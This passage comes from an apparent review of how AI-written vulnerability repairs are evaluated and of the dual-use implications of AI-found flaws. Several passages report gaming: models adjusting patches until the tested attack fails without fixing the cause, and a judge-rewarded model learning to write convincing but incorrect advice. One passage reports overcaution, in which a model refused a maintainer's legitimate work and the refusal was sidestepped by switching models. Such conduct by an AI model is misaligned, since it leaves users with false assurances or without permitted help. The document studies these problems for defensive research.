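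The scores are most convincing for comparing versions of one system trained on the same references, because the versions' outputs differ less in style. VulAdvisor's BLEU rose from 19.5 with ordinary fine-tuning to 20.4 with extra attention to distinctive names, 20.6 with extra weight on verbs and their objects, and 21.0 with both. A developer can use such numbers to decide which version to put through an expensive human evaluation. But gains this small are hard to interpret without a margin of error, which the paper doesn't give.

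Simple baselines would make the scores much easier to interpret. *Metrics Failure* recommends always reporting the score of an unchanged function and of at least one obviously useless patch. To check scores for written advice, a researcher could submit the same stock sentence for every flaw, such as "Add a check to ensure that the input is within bounds". If that sentence scored almost as well as a model's advice, the model's score would mostly reflect style.

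### Model judges and scoring rubrics

A model judge is a language model that reads an answer and grades it. Unlike BLEU, it can recognise that two differently worded suggestions describe the same repair, and it may detect when a single wrong word reverses a suggestion's meaning. *CODE-DITING* (2025) proposes a judge that reasons about whether code does what it should. The paper criticises similarity measures for needing good references and penalising correct solutions that differ from them.

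Repair researchers have begun to use such judges in training. According to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, the Vul-R2 system replaced reference matching with a trained model's assessment of the repair. This and the result from *Nemotron-Cascade* make judges look promising for grading code, the only task they were used for. A judge that can trace a program's logic may still be poor at predicting what a developer will do with written advice.

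The instructions matter as much as the model. A judge that only has to rate similarity will repeat the main weakness of the VulAdvisor ratings. A rubric, a fixed list of criteria, can direct it to the advice itself. Zhang and colleagues already wrote a suitable one for checking their references. It covers whether a suggestion:

- identifies the vulnerable code correctly
- gives practical steps for the repair
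- explains the reason, where an explanation is necessary

Separate grades for each criterion are more useful than a single number. VulAdvisor's failed advice on a buffer overflow named the right variable and described the danger, but used the wrong value to calculate the variable. This advice would pass the first and third criteria and fail the second. A developer who saw only an average might think it was mostly safe to follow.

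This rubric still needs a criterion that measures more directly whether following the advice would remove the flaw without blocking legitimate use. To grade that, the judge should see the function, the surrounding code and the real patch, and be told to accept other sound repairs. It cannot distinguish a sound alternative from a mistake if it sees only the reference.

Model judges may give higher grades to writing that resembles their own, which could skew the results when a related model wrote the references. Their grades can also vary between runs and change when a company updates the model, so a paper should state the model version, the full prompt and the number of runs. If a judge supplies the training reward, the repair model may learn to write suggestions that sound convincing but aren't correct. The final evaluation then needs a different judge, and preferably some human experts.

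A researcher can test a judge before relying on it, for example by reversing a comparison or changing a limit in some sound suggestions and rewording others without changing their meaning. A good judge should lower its grades for the first group but not the second, whereas BLEU would tend to do the opposite. Security experts should also grade a sample for correctness without seeing the judge's grades, because a judge that catches planted errors may still miss the subtler ones that models make.

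## Testing repairs by running them

The developers of PyYAML, a Python library for reading configuration files, released an incomplete fix for a flaw called CVE-2020-1747. Attackers could still use the library to run their own code, and the remaining flaw got its own record, CVE-2020-14343. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions similar incomplete fixes in the image library Pillow and the web framework Django.

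Even a project's own developers can miss part of a flaw, so a patch that looks right or resembles a reference patch may miss it too. Running the repaired program gives better evidence. Repair agents usually compile the patch, rerun the proof-of-concept attack and run the project's existing tests. Thorough evaluators also try variants of the attack that reach the same flaw in other ways, then have an expert confirm that the patch removes the cause.

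*PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch "plausible" if it passes the first three checks. Many published success rates count plausible patches, or even patches that have only compiled and stopped the proof of concept.

### Applying the patch and compiling the program

Checking that a patch compiles is an easy way to discard bad output, because a patch that doesn't compile repairs nothing. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mismatched two quotation marks in an otherwise ordinary patch. An agent built on the same model used a variable that didn't exist.

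Applying cleanly is weak evidence that a patch works. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote patches that applied cleanly for 13 of 23 flaws, but only two of its patches stopped the attack. A check that is too strict can also reject working patches. Two of the three working patches from DeepSeek V3 had small formatting errors, such as wrong line numbers, that a more tolerant program could correct.

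### Rerunning the proof of concept

VulnRepairEval, a benchmark built by Wang and colleagues, tests repairs by running exploits against them. It has 23 flaws in Python programs, with CVE records from 2017 to 2024. Each model received the vulnerable files and had to find the flaw and write a patch. The researchers then ran a working exploit against the original program and the patched one in separate, otherwise identical environments. A repair counted only if the exploit worked on the original and failed on the patched version.

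The test covered 12 models, the newest from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, repairing 5 of 23 flaws (21.7%). The other 11 models scored below 20%, and four of them, including GPT-4o, repaired nothing. The average was about 7%. Some models failed because they didn't detect the flaws. DeepSeek V3, for example, reported no vulnerability in 87% of cases. With only 23 flaws, one extra repair adds more than four percentage points to a model's score, so small differences between models mean little.

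The scores are low even though VulnRepairEval doesn't test whether a program's ordinary features still work after a patch. If a patch for the file server deleted the code that receives messages, the exploit would fail and the patch would count as a success.

In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, Garg and Degiovanni (2025) used tests of this kind to see whether models can repair unfamiliar flaws. They used 15 real flaws in Java programs and 41 artificial ones from an earlier project. That project had a small language model alter the repaired code, and kept only the changes that made the same tests fail in the same way as the original flaw. Fourteen models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, had one attempt at each flaw and saw only the vulnerable function.

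Of the 15 real flaws, 8 (53%) were repaired by at least one model, compared with only 10 of the 41 artificial ones (24%). This may be because the models remembered the real fixes, most of which had been public for years. However, 17 of the artificial flaws are variations on two of the real ones, and no model repaired any of those 19. Leaving them out gives 8 of 13 real flaws (62%) and 10 of 24 artificial ones (42%), a smaller gap that is weaker evidence of memorisation.

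The setup also made some repairs impossible. A complete fix for CVE-2017-5662 needs both a code change and a newer version of a library. The project sets that version in a separate file, which the models were not given.

A tester can make the proof-of-concept check stricter by removing the patch and confirming that the attack works again, which helps rule out the possibility that it stopped for an unrelated reason. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports that all 23 of its AI-written patches passed this stricter check, but warns that passing doesn't show that the patches are correct or that maintainers would accept them. The agent reported its own test results, the researchers didn't rerun the tests, and only 11 of the flaws were in an independent project.

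PyYAML's first fix would probably have passed both versions of this check if the tester had used only the attack from the original report.

### Running the project's own tests

PatchEval, a benchmark by Wei and colleagues, adds tests of the programs' ordinary features. The researchers collected 1,000 vulnerabilities in Python, JavaScript and Go programs, reported between 2015 and 2025 and covering 65 CWE types. Developers often mix a security fix with unrelated changes, so four security researchers reduced each official patch to the lines that removed the flaw. Eight more experienced reviewers then checked the reduced patches and revised 103.

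In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) also built an environment for running the affected program for 230 of these flaws. Each of the 230 has a proof of concept that works before the official patch and fails afterwards. The researchers adapted 192 of the proofs of concept from public tests and wrote the other 38. They also looked for project tests that covered the affected features, but found them for only 176 of the 230 flaws.

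PatchEval has two settings. In one, the model receives the vulnerable functions and only has to repair them. In the other, called end-to-end, an agent receives the whole project and a description of the flaw, and has to find the faulty code and repair it.

Wei and colleagues tested ten models, all released in 2025, and three agents. When they supplied the vulnerable functions, SWE-Agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, repairing 53 of 230 vulnerabilities (23.0%). Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 52 without an agent, at about a fiftieth of the cost. In the end-to-end setting, the best agent, OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired 43 (18.7%). On average, the systems repaired 32.5% of vulnerabilities whose official patch changed one to five lines, compared with 7.7% of those whose patch changed more than 20.

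Across all 13 systems in the first setting, 638 patches stopped the proof of concept, but 81 of these (13%) failed the project's tests because they broke an ordinary feature.

The models did much better when they could see the results of failed tests and try again. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 52 successful repairs to 122 with up to five rounds of feedback, and to 134 with up to ten. These gains are hard to interpret because the feedback came from the same tests that decided the score. A model could keep adjusting its patch until the attack used in the test failed, without fixing the underlying flaw.

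Models from 2026 are far better at this. *SoK* (2026), a survey from November, reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84% of the flaws in another benchmark of real CVEs. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights are public, fixed 80%. The gap between these scores and PatchEval's 23.0% is only a rough measure of progress, because the two benchmarks use different flaws and tests.

Existing tests are also limited because they were written before anyone knew about the flaw. They may never run the code that the patch changes, or may run it without checking the result.

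### Trying variants of the attack

Ma and colleagues built variant tests into their benchmark, LiLCVE, which covers 116 flaws in software that works with language models. In 41 of them, an attack has to pass through the language model, for example when a program runs database commands that the model generated. The other 75 are more conventional.

For each flaw, the researchers started with a known attack and looked for other attacks with the same cause. They kept a variant only if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the officially fixed one. The benchmark has 429 security tests and 411 tests of ordinary features, and a patch must pass all the tests of both kinds for its flaw.

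The researchers tested five repair systems with each of four models. In OpenHands, GPT-4o, from 2024, repaired 17% of the conventional flaws and 7% of the flaws that involve a model. In the same agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 60% of the conventional flaws, and GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 54% of those that involve a model. Across all 20 combinations, the repair rate was about 11 percentage points lower for flaws that involve a model. The official fixes for these flaws were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for conventional flaws.

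Of the 571 failed attempts on these harder flaws, 219 (38%) kept the tested features working but let at least one attack through. Another 120 (21%) stopped the attacks but broke something else. One patch for a chatbot interface blocked three variants of the attack but missed another because some messages took a route that skipped the new check. A patch for another program searched database commands for dangerous keywords, so it also rejected harmless queries containing a word such as "attach".

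Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested newer models on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. They were concerned that agents take shortcuts when given a crash report. In an earlier benchmark, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of tasks when the only test was the original proof of concept. But 81% of its patches changed a function listed in the crash report, which shows where the program failed, not necessarily where the mistake is.

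In CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in the programming language mruby, the compiler prepared some data wrongly, and the part that runs the compiled program later crashed. The official patch corrected the compiler. The agent instead added a check where the crash occurred. This stopped that crash, but related operations still crashed and some programs could silently produce wrong results.

PatchBench uses only flaws whose real fix is outside the functions in the crash report. To make remembered patches less useful, the researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code. They ran each program on many altered inputs and typically found more than 30 that triggered the same flaw. They also ran harmless inputs and compared the program's output with that of a correctly patched version.

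The table shows the share of tasks that seven of the 11 agents passed at each stage. Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck were the top three systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran until August 2025. The researchers updated them with 2026 models.

| Agent and model | Original attack fails | All variants fail | Ordinary behaviour intact | Passes everything |
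|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, both of these models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

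The best agent solved only about three-fifths of the tasks. Ranking agents by the original proof of concept is also misleading, because GPT-5 beat Gemini 3.5 Flash by 18 percentage points on that test but solved slightly fewer tasks overall.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult flaws, so 59.2% probably understates how well the agent would do on typical ones. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task lifted Codex to only 61.5%.

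Comparing the program's output on harmless inputs caught mistakes that the other tests missed. Without this comparison, the agents' success rates would have been 8.1 percentage points higher on average. Shen and colleagues examined by hand the 18 Codex patches that failed only this test and found that none had repaired the flaw properly.

However, this comparison needs a correct patch, which doesn't exist for a newly found flaw. A tester can compare the repaired program with the vulnerable version instead, but a good repair sometimes has to change the program's normal output.

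Another approach is to have an AI agent attack each finished patch. *P2Patch* (2026) did this for 101 C, C++ and Java vulnerabilities. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent got past patches that had already passed the initial tests. The system then added each successful attack to the tests and repaired the program again. On tests it hadn't used during repair, one measure of blocked attacks rose from 0.78 to 0.85 and another from 0.42 to 0.63. Attacks like these might have exposed PyYAML's incomplete fix, but failing to find a new attack doesn't prove that none exists.

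### What expert reviewers find

An expert can work out why the attack succeeded and check whether the patch removes that cause. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* describes such judgements as usually reliable but too slow for today's backlogs.

The best evidence on what experts catch comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed after the final. Seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. The scored projects contained 63 planted flaws, most written for the competition so that models couldn't have memorised the fixes.

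Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, had a patch accuracy of 83.8%, and Trail of Bits' Buttercup had 79.2%. Two other teams had only 31.7% and 23.3%, largely because their systems submitted bursts of bad patches for a few challenges. Shellphish reached 100%, possibly because it filtered its patches strictly and ran each repaired program on unusual inputs for five minutes before submitting the patch. The teams found 25 previously unknown flaws in real software and patched 12 of them.

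Zhang and colleagues then gave the 63 planted flaws to two simpler agents: Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a small patching agent from Atlantis. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and received a working proof of concept for each flaw. Two experts reviewed each patch that compiled, stopped the proof of concept and passed the project's tests.

MultiRetrieval's patches passed the automatic checks for 57 flaws, but the experts rejected the patches for 26 of them (46%). Claude Code's patches passed for 53 flaws, and the experts rejected those for 20 (38%). MultiRetrieval was ahead on automatic testing alone, but after the expert review Claude Code led by 33 repairs to 31.

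Some of the rejected patches treated only the symptom. For endless loops, the agents often set an arbitrary limit on repetitions instead of correcting the condition that should have ended the loop. Other patches blocked one route to the flaw and left another open. One patch for an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another introduced a memory leak.

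Expert review is still useful after more thorough testing. Shen and colleagues manually reviewed patches that had passed every PatchBench test and found that 7.1% of Codex's patches and 6.8% of Atlantis's left part of the cause in place. These rates are much lower than 38% and 46%, probably because the variants and output comparisons had already removed many bad patches. Newer models may also have helped, and the flaws were different.

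The review by Zhang and colleagues shows why few studies check patches this thoroughly. Generating Claude Code's patches cost about $120, while checking them took one person a week. Experts also make mistakes. PatchEval's second group of reviewers had to revise about a tenth of the official patches the first group had prepared, and Shen and colleagues discarded tasks in which the developers' own fix didn't address the cause of the vulnerability.

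Rejection isn't inevitable, though. According to *SoK*, Linux kernel maintainers have merged fixes from an agent called PortGPT.

### Using a model instead of a reviewer

A language model can review thousands of patches without tests or a working copy of the program. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compare patches with the official fixes and decide whether each was a valid repair. On the 230 flaws with tests, the models agreed with the test results in 76% to 81% of cases. The researchers concluded that a model could be a practical substitute for tests when an approximate answer is enough.

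Those percentages look much less impressive given how many patches were bad. Of the 230 patches GPT-4.1 wrote, 187 failed the tests, so rejecting every patch would have agreed with the tests 81.3% of the time. The GPT-4.1 judge agreed with the tests on 81.1% of these patches, and the Gemini judge on 77.2%. The researchers used both judges on patches from three models, and only one of the six results was better than rejecting every patch, by less than half a percentage point.

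The judges' verdicts were better than chance, however. GPT-4.1 accepted 32 of its own patches, and the agreement rate implies that about half of those had passed the tests, compared with 19% of all its patches. A model's acceptance of a patch might help a team decide which patches to test first, but it's a poor reason to install one.

The two judges also applied different standards. Of the patches GPT-4.1 wrote for the full set of 1,000 flaws, GPT-4.1 itself accepted 160 as equivalent to the official fix, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 254. A judge that only reads code can also miss simple mistakes. One judge approved a patch for the monitoring program Grafana and praised how it prevented an attack, but the patched program didn't compile.

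Newer judges may be better. *SoK* reports that a model agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases on a benchmark of real fixes. But that figure also depends on how many patches the human readers accepted. If they had accepted 80%, for example, a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them 80% of the time.

### Whether working patches resemble the official fix

Similarity scores reward patches that resemble the developers' own, so it matters how often working patches do. Shen and colleagues measured this with DiffBLEU, a version of CodeBLEU for code changes:

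DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU + 0.3 × keyword match + 0.2 × syntax match + 0.2 × data-flow match

The BLEU and keyword scores cover only the edit, and they treat added and removed lines differently. The syntax and data-flow scores also cover the nearby code that affects the edit or depends on it. The researchers treated a score above 0.75 as a sign that the model had memorised the official patch.

On the earlier benchmark, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original attack in 97.3% of tasks, but only 22.0% of its patches scored above 0.75, so most of the patches that stopped the attack didn't closely resemble the developers' fix. Many of them may still have been wrong, since the proof of concept was the only test.

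The same models wrote patches more similar to the official ones when they worked through an agent. Without Codex, 8.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's patches had a similarity score above 0.75. Shen and colleagues suggest that seeing more of the project helps a model recall the official fix. But a high score doesn't prove memorisation. An agent may also write a similar patch because it understands the code better, especially when the obvious repair is a one-line check.

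PatchBench gives a stricter comparison because its tests are much harder to pass. Almost none of the agents' patches scored above 0.75 for similarity, yet Codex solved 59.2% of the tasks. The researchers had rewritten the code to make remembered patches less useful, which also makes close matches less likely. Even so, anyone who used that threshold to decide which patches worked would have rejected nearly all the successful repairs.

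## How the same abilities serve attack and defence

Much of what a model writes about a vulnerability is useful to attackers as well as defenders, a property security researchers call dual use. Administrators can use severity ratings to decide which flaw to repair first, and attackers can use the same ratings to decide which to study. If a patch repairs a file server by adding a check on message length, anyone who reads the patch can see that the old version lacks that check.

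How much a model's output helps an attacker depends on what is already public. The NVD publishes severity scores, so a model that rates a published flaw gives an attacker little new information. A private list of unpublished flaws is far more sensitive. For example, most of the possible flaws that Claude models have found in open-source projects were still awaiting outside review in November 2026. Anyone who stole that list, sorted by severity, would learn of many flaws before the maintainers did.

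The two sides also want different rankings. CVSS gives the most weight to impact, which suits a defender who worries about damage. An attacker who wants to break into thousands of machines cares more about how many people run the program and how few preconditions the attack needs. *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please* (Shah, 2026) argues that Log4Shell and two later flaws led to mass break-ins because they needed so few preconditions, and that several heavily publicised flaws from autumn 2026 are much less practical to exploit on that scale. Shah wants those patched too, but fears that constant alarms will make defenders slower to react to the next serious flaw. A model that rates too many flaws Critical could have the same effect.

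In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers for Google, reported the first exploit for a previously unknown flaw that it believed criminals had developed with AI. According to The Next Web, the code contained invented CVSS severity scores and textbook-style explanations. The scores don't show that the criminals used ratings to choose their target, because the model may have added them only because security write-ups usually include them. The vendor patched the flaw, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that the discovery "may have prevented" the planned attack.

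### What a repair gives away

A patch reveals more to an attacker than a severity rating does, because it shows where the flaw is. A written repair suggestion can reveal even more, because a good one identifies the faulty code and explains the danger. The harm comes mostly from the delay before users install the fix. In open-source projects, the fix is often public before most users can get it.

Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses flaws that a project has fixed in its main code but not in a version it has released. Bressers says these used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. A maintainer can search for them to see which releases still need a fix, but an attacker who runs the same search gets a list of flaws that the developers have already confirmed and located.

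Testing a repair is also dual use, because the best way to test a patch is to attack the patched program. A model that refuses to produce any attack can't check its own patch this way.

### What each side has to do

An attacker needs only one route that works and usually finds out quickly whether an attempt succeeded, while a defender has to close every route to the flaw, keep the program working and get the fix installed. The best agent in PatchBench nearly always stopped the original attack but passed all the tests on only about three-fifths of the tasks. The benchmark doesn't test whether fixes get installed.

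Getting a fix installed is harder for some developers than others. Google can send a fix straight to people's copies of Chrome, but the maintainer of a shared library has to wait for other developers to include the new version in their products, and then for those developers' customers to update.

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues that models now suggest so many possible flaws that the hard part for defenders is telling which are real, and that attackers probably have the same problem. Attackers can be less thorough, though, because they can move on if a few attempts on a suspected flaw fail, while the maintainer still has to decide whether it needs repair.

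Defenders have advantages over attackers. They can search their code before releasing it, they know how their own systems are set up, and a single good patch protects everyone who installs it.

### Google's finding on patches and exploits

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, describes the first AI system the group's analysts had found that turned newly released patches into exploits and launched them without a person involved. Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) notes that two months earlier, the group had said it had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets.

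The system was on a server that its operator had left exposed. The server also held data stolen from victims. The system dealt with popular web applications, and data about the victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education sites.

That stolen data is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same server held conventional attack tools that could have obtained it. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a comment in the system's settings described it as a pilot. The finding therefore shows that somebody built and ran such a system, but not how often its exploits worked. Many AI-written exploits don't work, and Markovic also reports that defenders have to sort through large numbers of them, which wastes time even when they do no harm.

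Google's analysts think that attackers may find it more efficient to use models on patched flaws than to search for unknown ones, because they have only a limited amount of material to examine. This seems right, since a patch may change ten lines in a million-line program, and those lines are close to the flaw.

Defenders also use language models to write exploits. After two flaws in PaperCut's print management software were disclosed, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day, Riley reports. A defender can use such an exploit to check whether a patch works or whether monitoring software would detect an attack.

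### How little a model needs to know

A model may not need to see a patch to write an exploit. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, helps maintain cohttp, a web library for the OCaml programming language. In August 2026 a user privately reported a flaw in the library that they had found with Claude Fable. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes giving an AI agent the affected code and a rough idea of the problem. The agent found several related flaws and took under a minute to produce an exploit that worked on a test server.

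Madhavapeddy then posted the proposed fix publicly for other developers to review, which normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that matched the flaw. He concluded that automated systems were watching public code for security fixes.

The ten-minute figure is less certain than the rest of the story. Scanners have tried this common kind of attack on websites for decades, so some of the requests may have arrived by coincidence. A stronger test would compare traffic before and after a fix appeared, for this site and for many other projects.

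The agent also had more than a "rumour" to work from. It knew which library to examine and what kind of mistake to look for, and an expert was directing it. An older experiment by Fang and colleagues, which Madhavapeddy cites, gives some idea of how much a hint helps. A GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when it had their CVE descriptions and one (7%) when it didn't. A CVE description is more detailed than a rumour, but current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and should need less help.

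Madhavapeddy wrote in a post that the fix now matters less than knowing that a flaw exists. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that this speed seems incompatible with the way open-source projects keep new flaws secret. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) repeated both comments for a wider audience in September but added no new evidence.

### Whether embargoes still work

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. Researchers tell the maintainers, who may tell companies that distribute the software, and everyone publishes at an agreed time. If a hint is enough to find the flaw, each additional person who knows about the embargo makes the secret harder to keep.

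In 2026, two serious flaws in PHP, the language behind much of the web, tested this arrangement. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, gives the sequence:

- **August 11:** The security firm Calif reported the first flaw, working under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme.
- **August 24:** Another firm, Wiz, sent its own report.
- **September 18:** OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause and further ways to attack it.
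- **October 20:** The flaws' CVE identifiers leaked. PHP announced that it would release the fix a day early, and half an hour later Calif posted a video of a working attack by mistake.
- **October 21:** The software company Chainguard, which had received the patch in confidence, shipped it more than six hours before the agreed time.

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that after one of the researchers mentioned a PHP flaw was coming, his team found the same flaws that night with a leading AI model. Moussouris commented that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." Lorenc defended the early release, saying attackers were already using the flaws. The PHP Foundation disagreed and said its team had found no working public exploit.

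Moussouris, who has organised such disclosures since 2008, thinks the coordination problem mostly predates AI. That year, Dan Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about a flaw in the internet's naming system, but a security company accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out. AI increases the number of finders, all of whom have to join the embargo.

The PHP case can also support embargoes. The embargo lasted ten weeks before the identifiers leaked, even though at least three groups had found problems in the same code, and the maintainers used that time to repair every supported version. Someone else may have found the flaws and kept quiet, but publishing in August would have revealed them to every attacker before a fix existed.

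*Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) makes a similar case from the defenders' side, arguing that even a short embargo is useful if its members keep to it. Semgrep, the security company where Space Rogue works, used a day's notice of another flaw to add protections to its product and prepare messages to customers. Another company then published roughly six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch.

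Madhavapeddy's strongest evidence against long embargoes is from Google's M-Trends report, which gives an average time to exploit of minus seven days. This means that attacks on the flaws it covers began, on average, a week before the patch. The average doesn't describe a typical flaw, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could lower it a lot. But when attackers already know about a flaw, keeping it secret mainly delays the warning to users.

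Some projects now keep only reports of the worst flaws private. Bressers (2026) explains in *Dear Open Source Developers* that a new curl policy asks people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Bressers supports the change because maintainers receive too many reports to handle them all in private.

This policy makes an accurate severity rating much more important, because someone has to rate the flaw before deciding where to report it. A researcher who rates a High flaw as Medium would publish it before a fix exists, and one wrong CVSS label can be enough to cause that mistake. When the rating is borderline, a private report is safer because the maintainers can publish it later, whereas publication can't be undone.

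Faster releases would reduce the need for secrecy. According to a comment under Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy proposes developing fixes in private, releasing software continuously and blocking attacks at the network while users wait for an update. But private development means that fewer people review the fix, and frequent releases leave users less time to test each one.

### Giving the strongest models to selected defenders

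AI companies can also limit who gets these abilities. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions. According to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

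Early access to a new model is meant to give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have equally good models. Mozilla's experience suggests this can work. With early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of Firefox, according to a statement quoted in *Weakly Link 26/17*. Attackers can no longer use those flaws against anyone who has updated.

Early access helps defenders less if they can't patch bugs quickly enough. Microsoft also had Mythos Preview, and a ProPublica story republished by Techdirt reports that the model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in the company's SharePoint software in April alone. In May, a manager told colleagues that the model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them. A company in this position has a longer list of known, unpatched flaws to keep secret.

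Restricted access also leaves out many maintainers of shared software. Companies use Madhavapeddy's libraries, but he had no access to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders. A wider programme would reach more maintainers, but it would also give attackers more accounts to steal and more chances to pose as defenders.

### Filtering requests

A misuse filter is a program that examines users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks any that look harmful. It lets a company offer a strong model to everyone without checking each customer first. But a maintainer testing a patch and an attacker looking for victims may make almost the same request.

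When Madhavapeddy asked Claude Fable to look for related flaws in his own library, it refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, did the work instead. In this case the filter inconvenienced a defender and would not have stopped an attacker, who could have switched models just as easily. One refusal can't show how well the filter works overall. It may deter people who don't know which other models would comply, and unfiltered models may not be good enough for harder attacks.

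A filter could require proof that the user maintains the code, such as control of the project's account. That would have helped Madhavapeddy, but it would not help a company checking someone else's library before using it.

### Removing attack material from training

Filters offer little protection once a company publishes a model's weights, because users can run the model without the filters. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data before releasing it in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%.

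Removing the material made the model fail 19% of the test's tasks instead of 9.5%, but this undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points). Most of the ability probably came from general skill at reading and writing code, which Moonshot could hardly remove without ruining the product.

Moonshot published the weights in November. Anyone with enough computing power can now fine-tune the model on attack material and may recover some of what the company removed. The removal could also make the model worse at defence, since recognising an attack and repairing the flaw behind it draw on much of the same knowledge. A hacking score alone can't measure that loss, so developers who remove such material should also report how well the model rates and repairs flaws with and without it.

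### How developers and governments measure cyber ability

AI companies' safety frameworks set out which abilities call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's cyber capability as High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, including by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The test in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is whether a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no formal threshold for it.

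None of these definitions counts severity rating or repair. It makes sense to omit rating, which adds little danger when the flaw is already public. Omitting repair is harder to justify, because a model that can explain what a patch fixes can do part of the work of attacking unpatched copies. Tests of exploitation should detect this ability indirectly if some of them give the model a patch to start from.

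The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures attacks by how long they would take a person. *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, at its release, could carry out attacks that take people 30 minutes. A length of time is easier to interpret than a percentage on an unfamiliar test, but the result depends on how much the evaluator lets the model write. AISI set a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and models managed longer attacks when it allowed more, as a well-funded attacker could.

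AISI's time measure doesn't cover rating or repair either, so it can't show whether a new model helps defenders as much as attackers. An evaluator could test the model's attack and repair abilities on the same flaws, measuring how often it exploits each one and how often it writes a patch that blocks variants of the attack and keeps the program working. The two success rates still wouldn't be directly comparable, because someone has to install the patch before it protects anyone.

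## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Researchers disagree about whether better models help attackers or defenders more. The disagreement is partly about what happens when both sides find more flaws, and partly about how quickly defenders can develop and install patches for known flaws.

### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, built a simple model of two sides searching the same software. It counts zero-days, meaning flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. If the software has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the expected number is:

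Zero-days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

Suppose the file server has 100 flaws and both sides always find equally many.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put in more effort, attackers benefit at first because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further effort by both helps defenders.

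Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their model that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. They tried relaxing these assumptions and expect the same pattern under reasonable changes to them.

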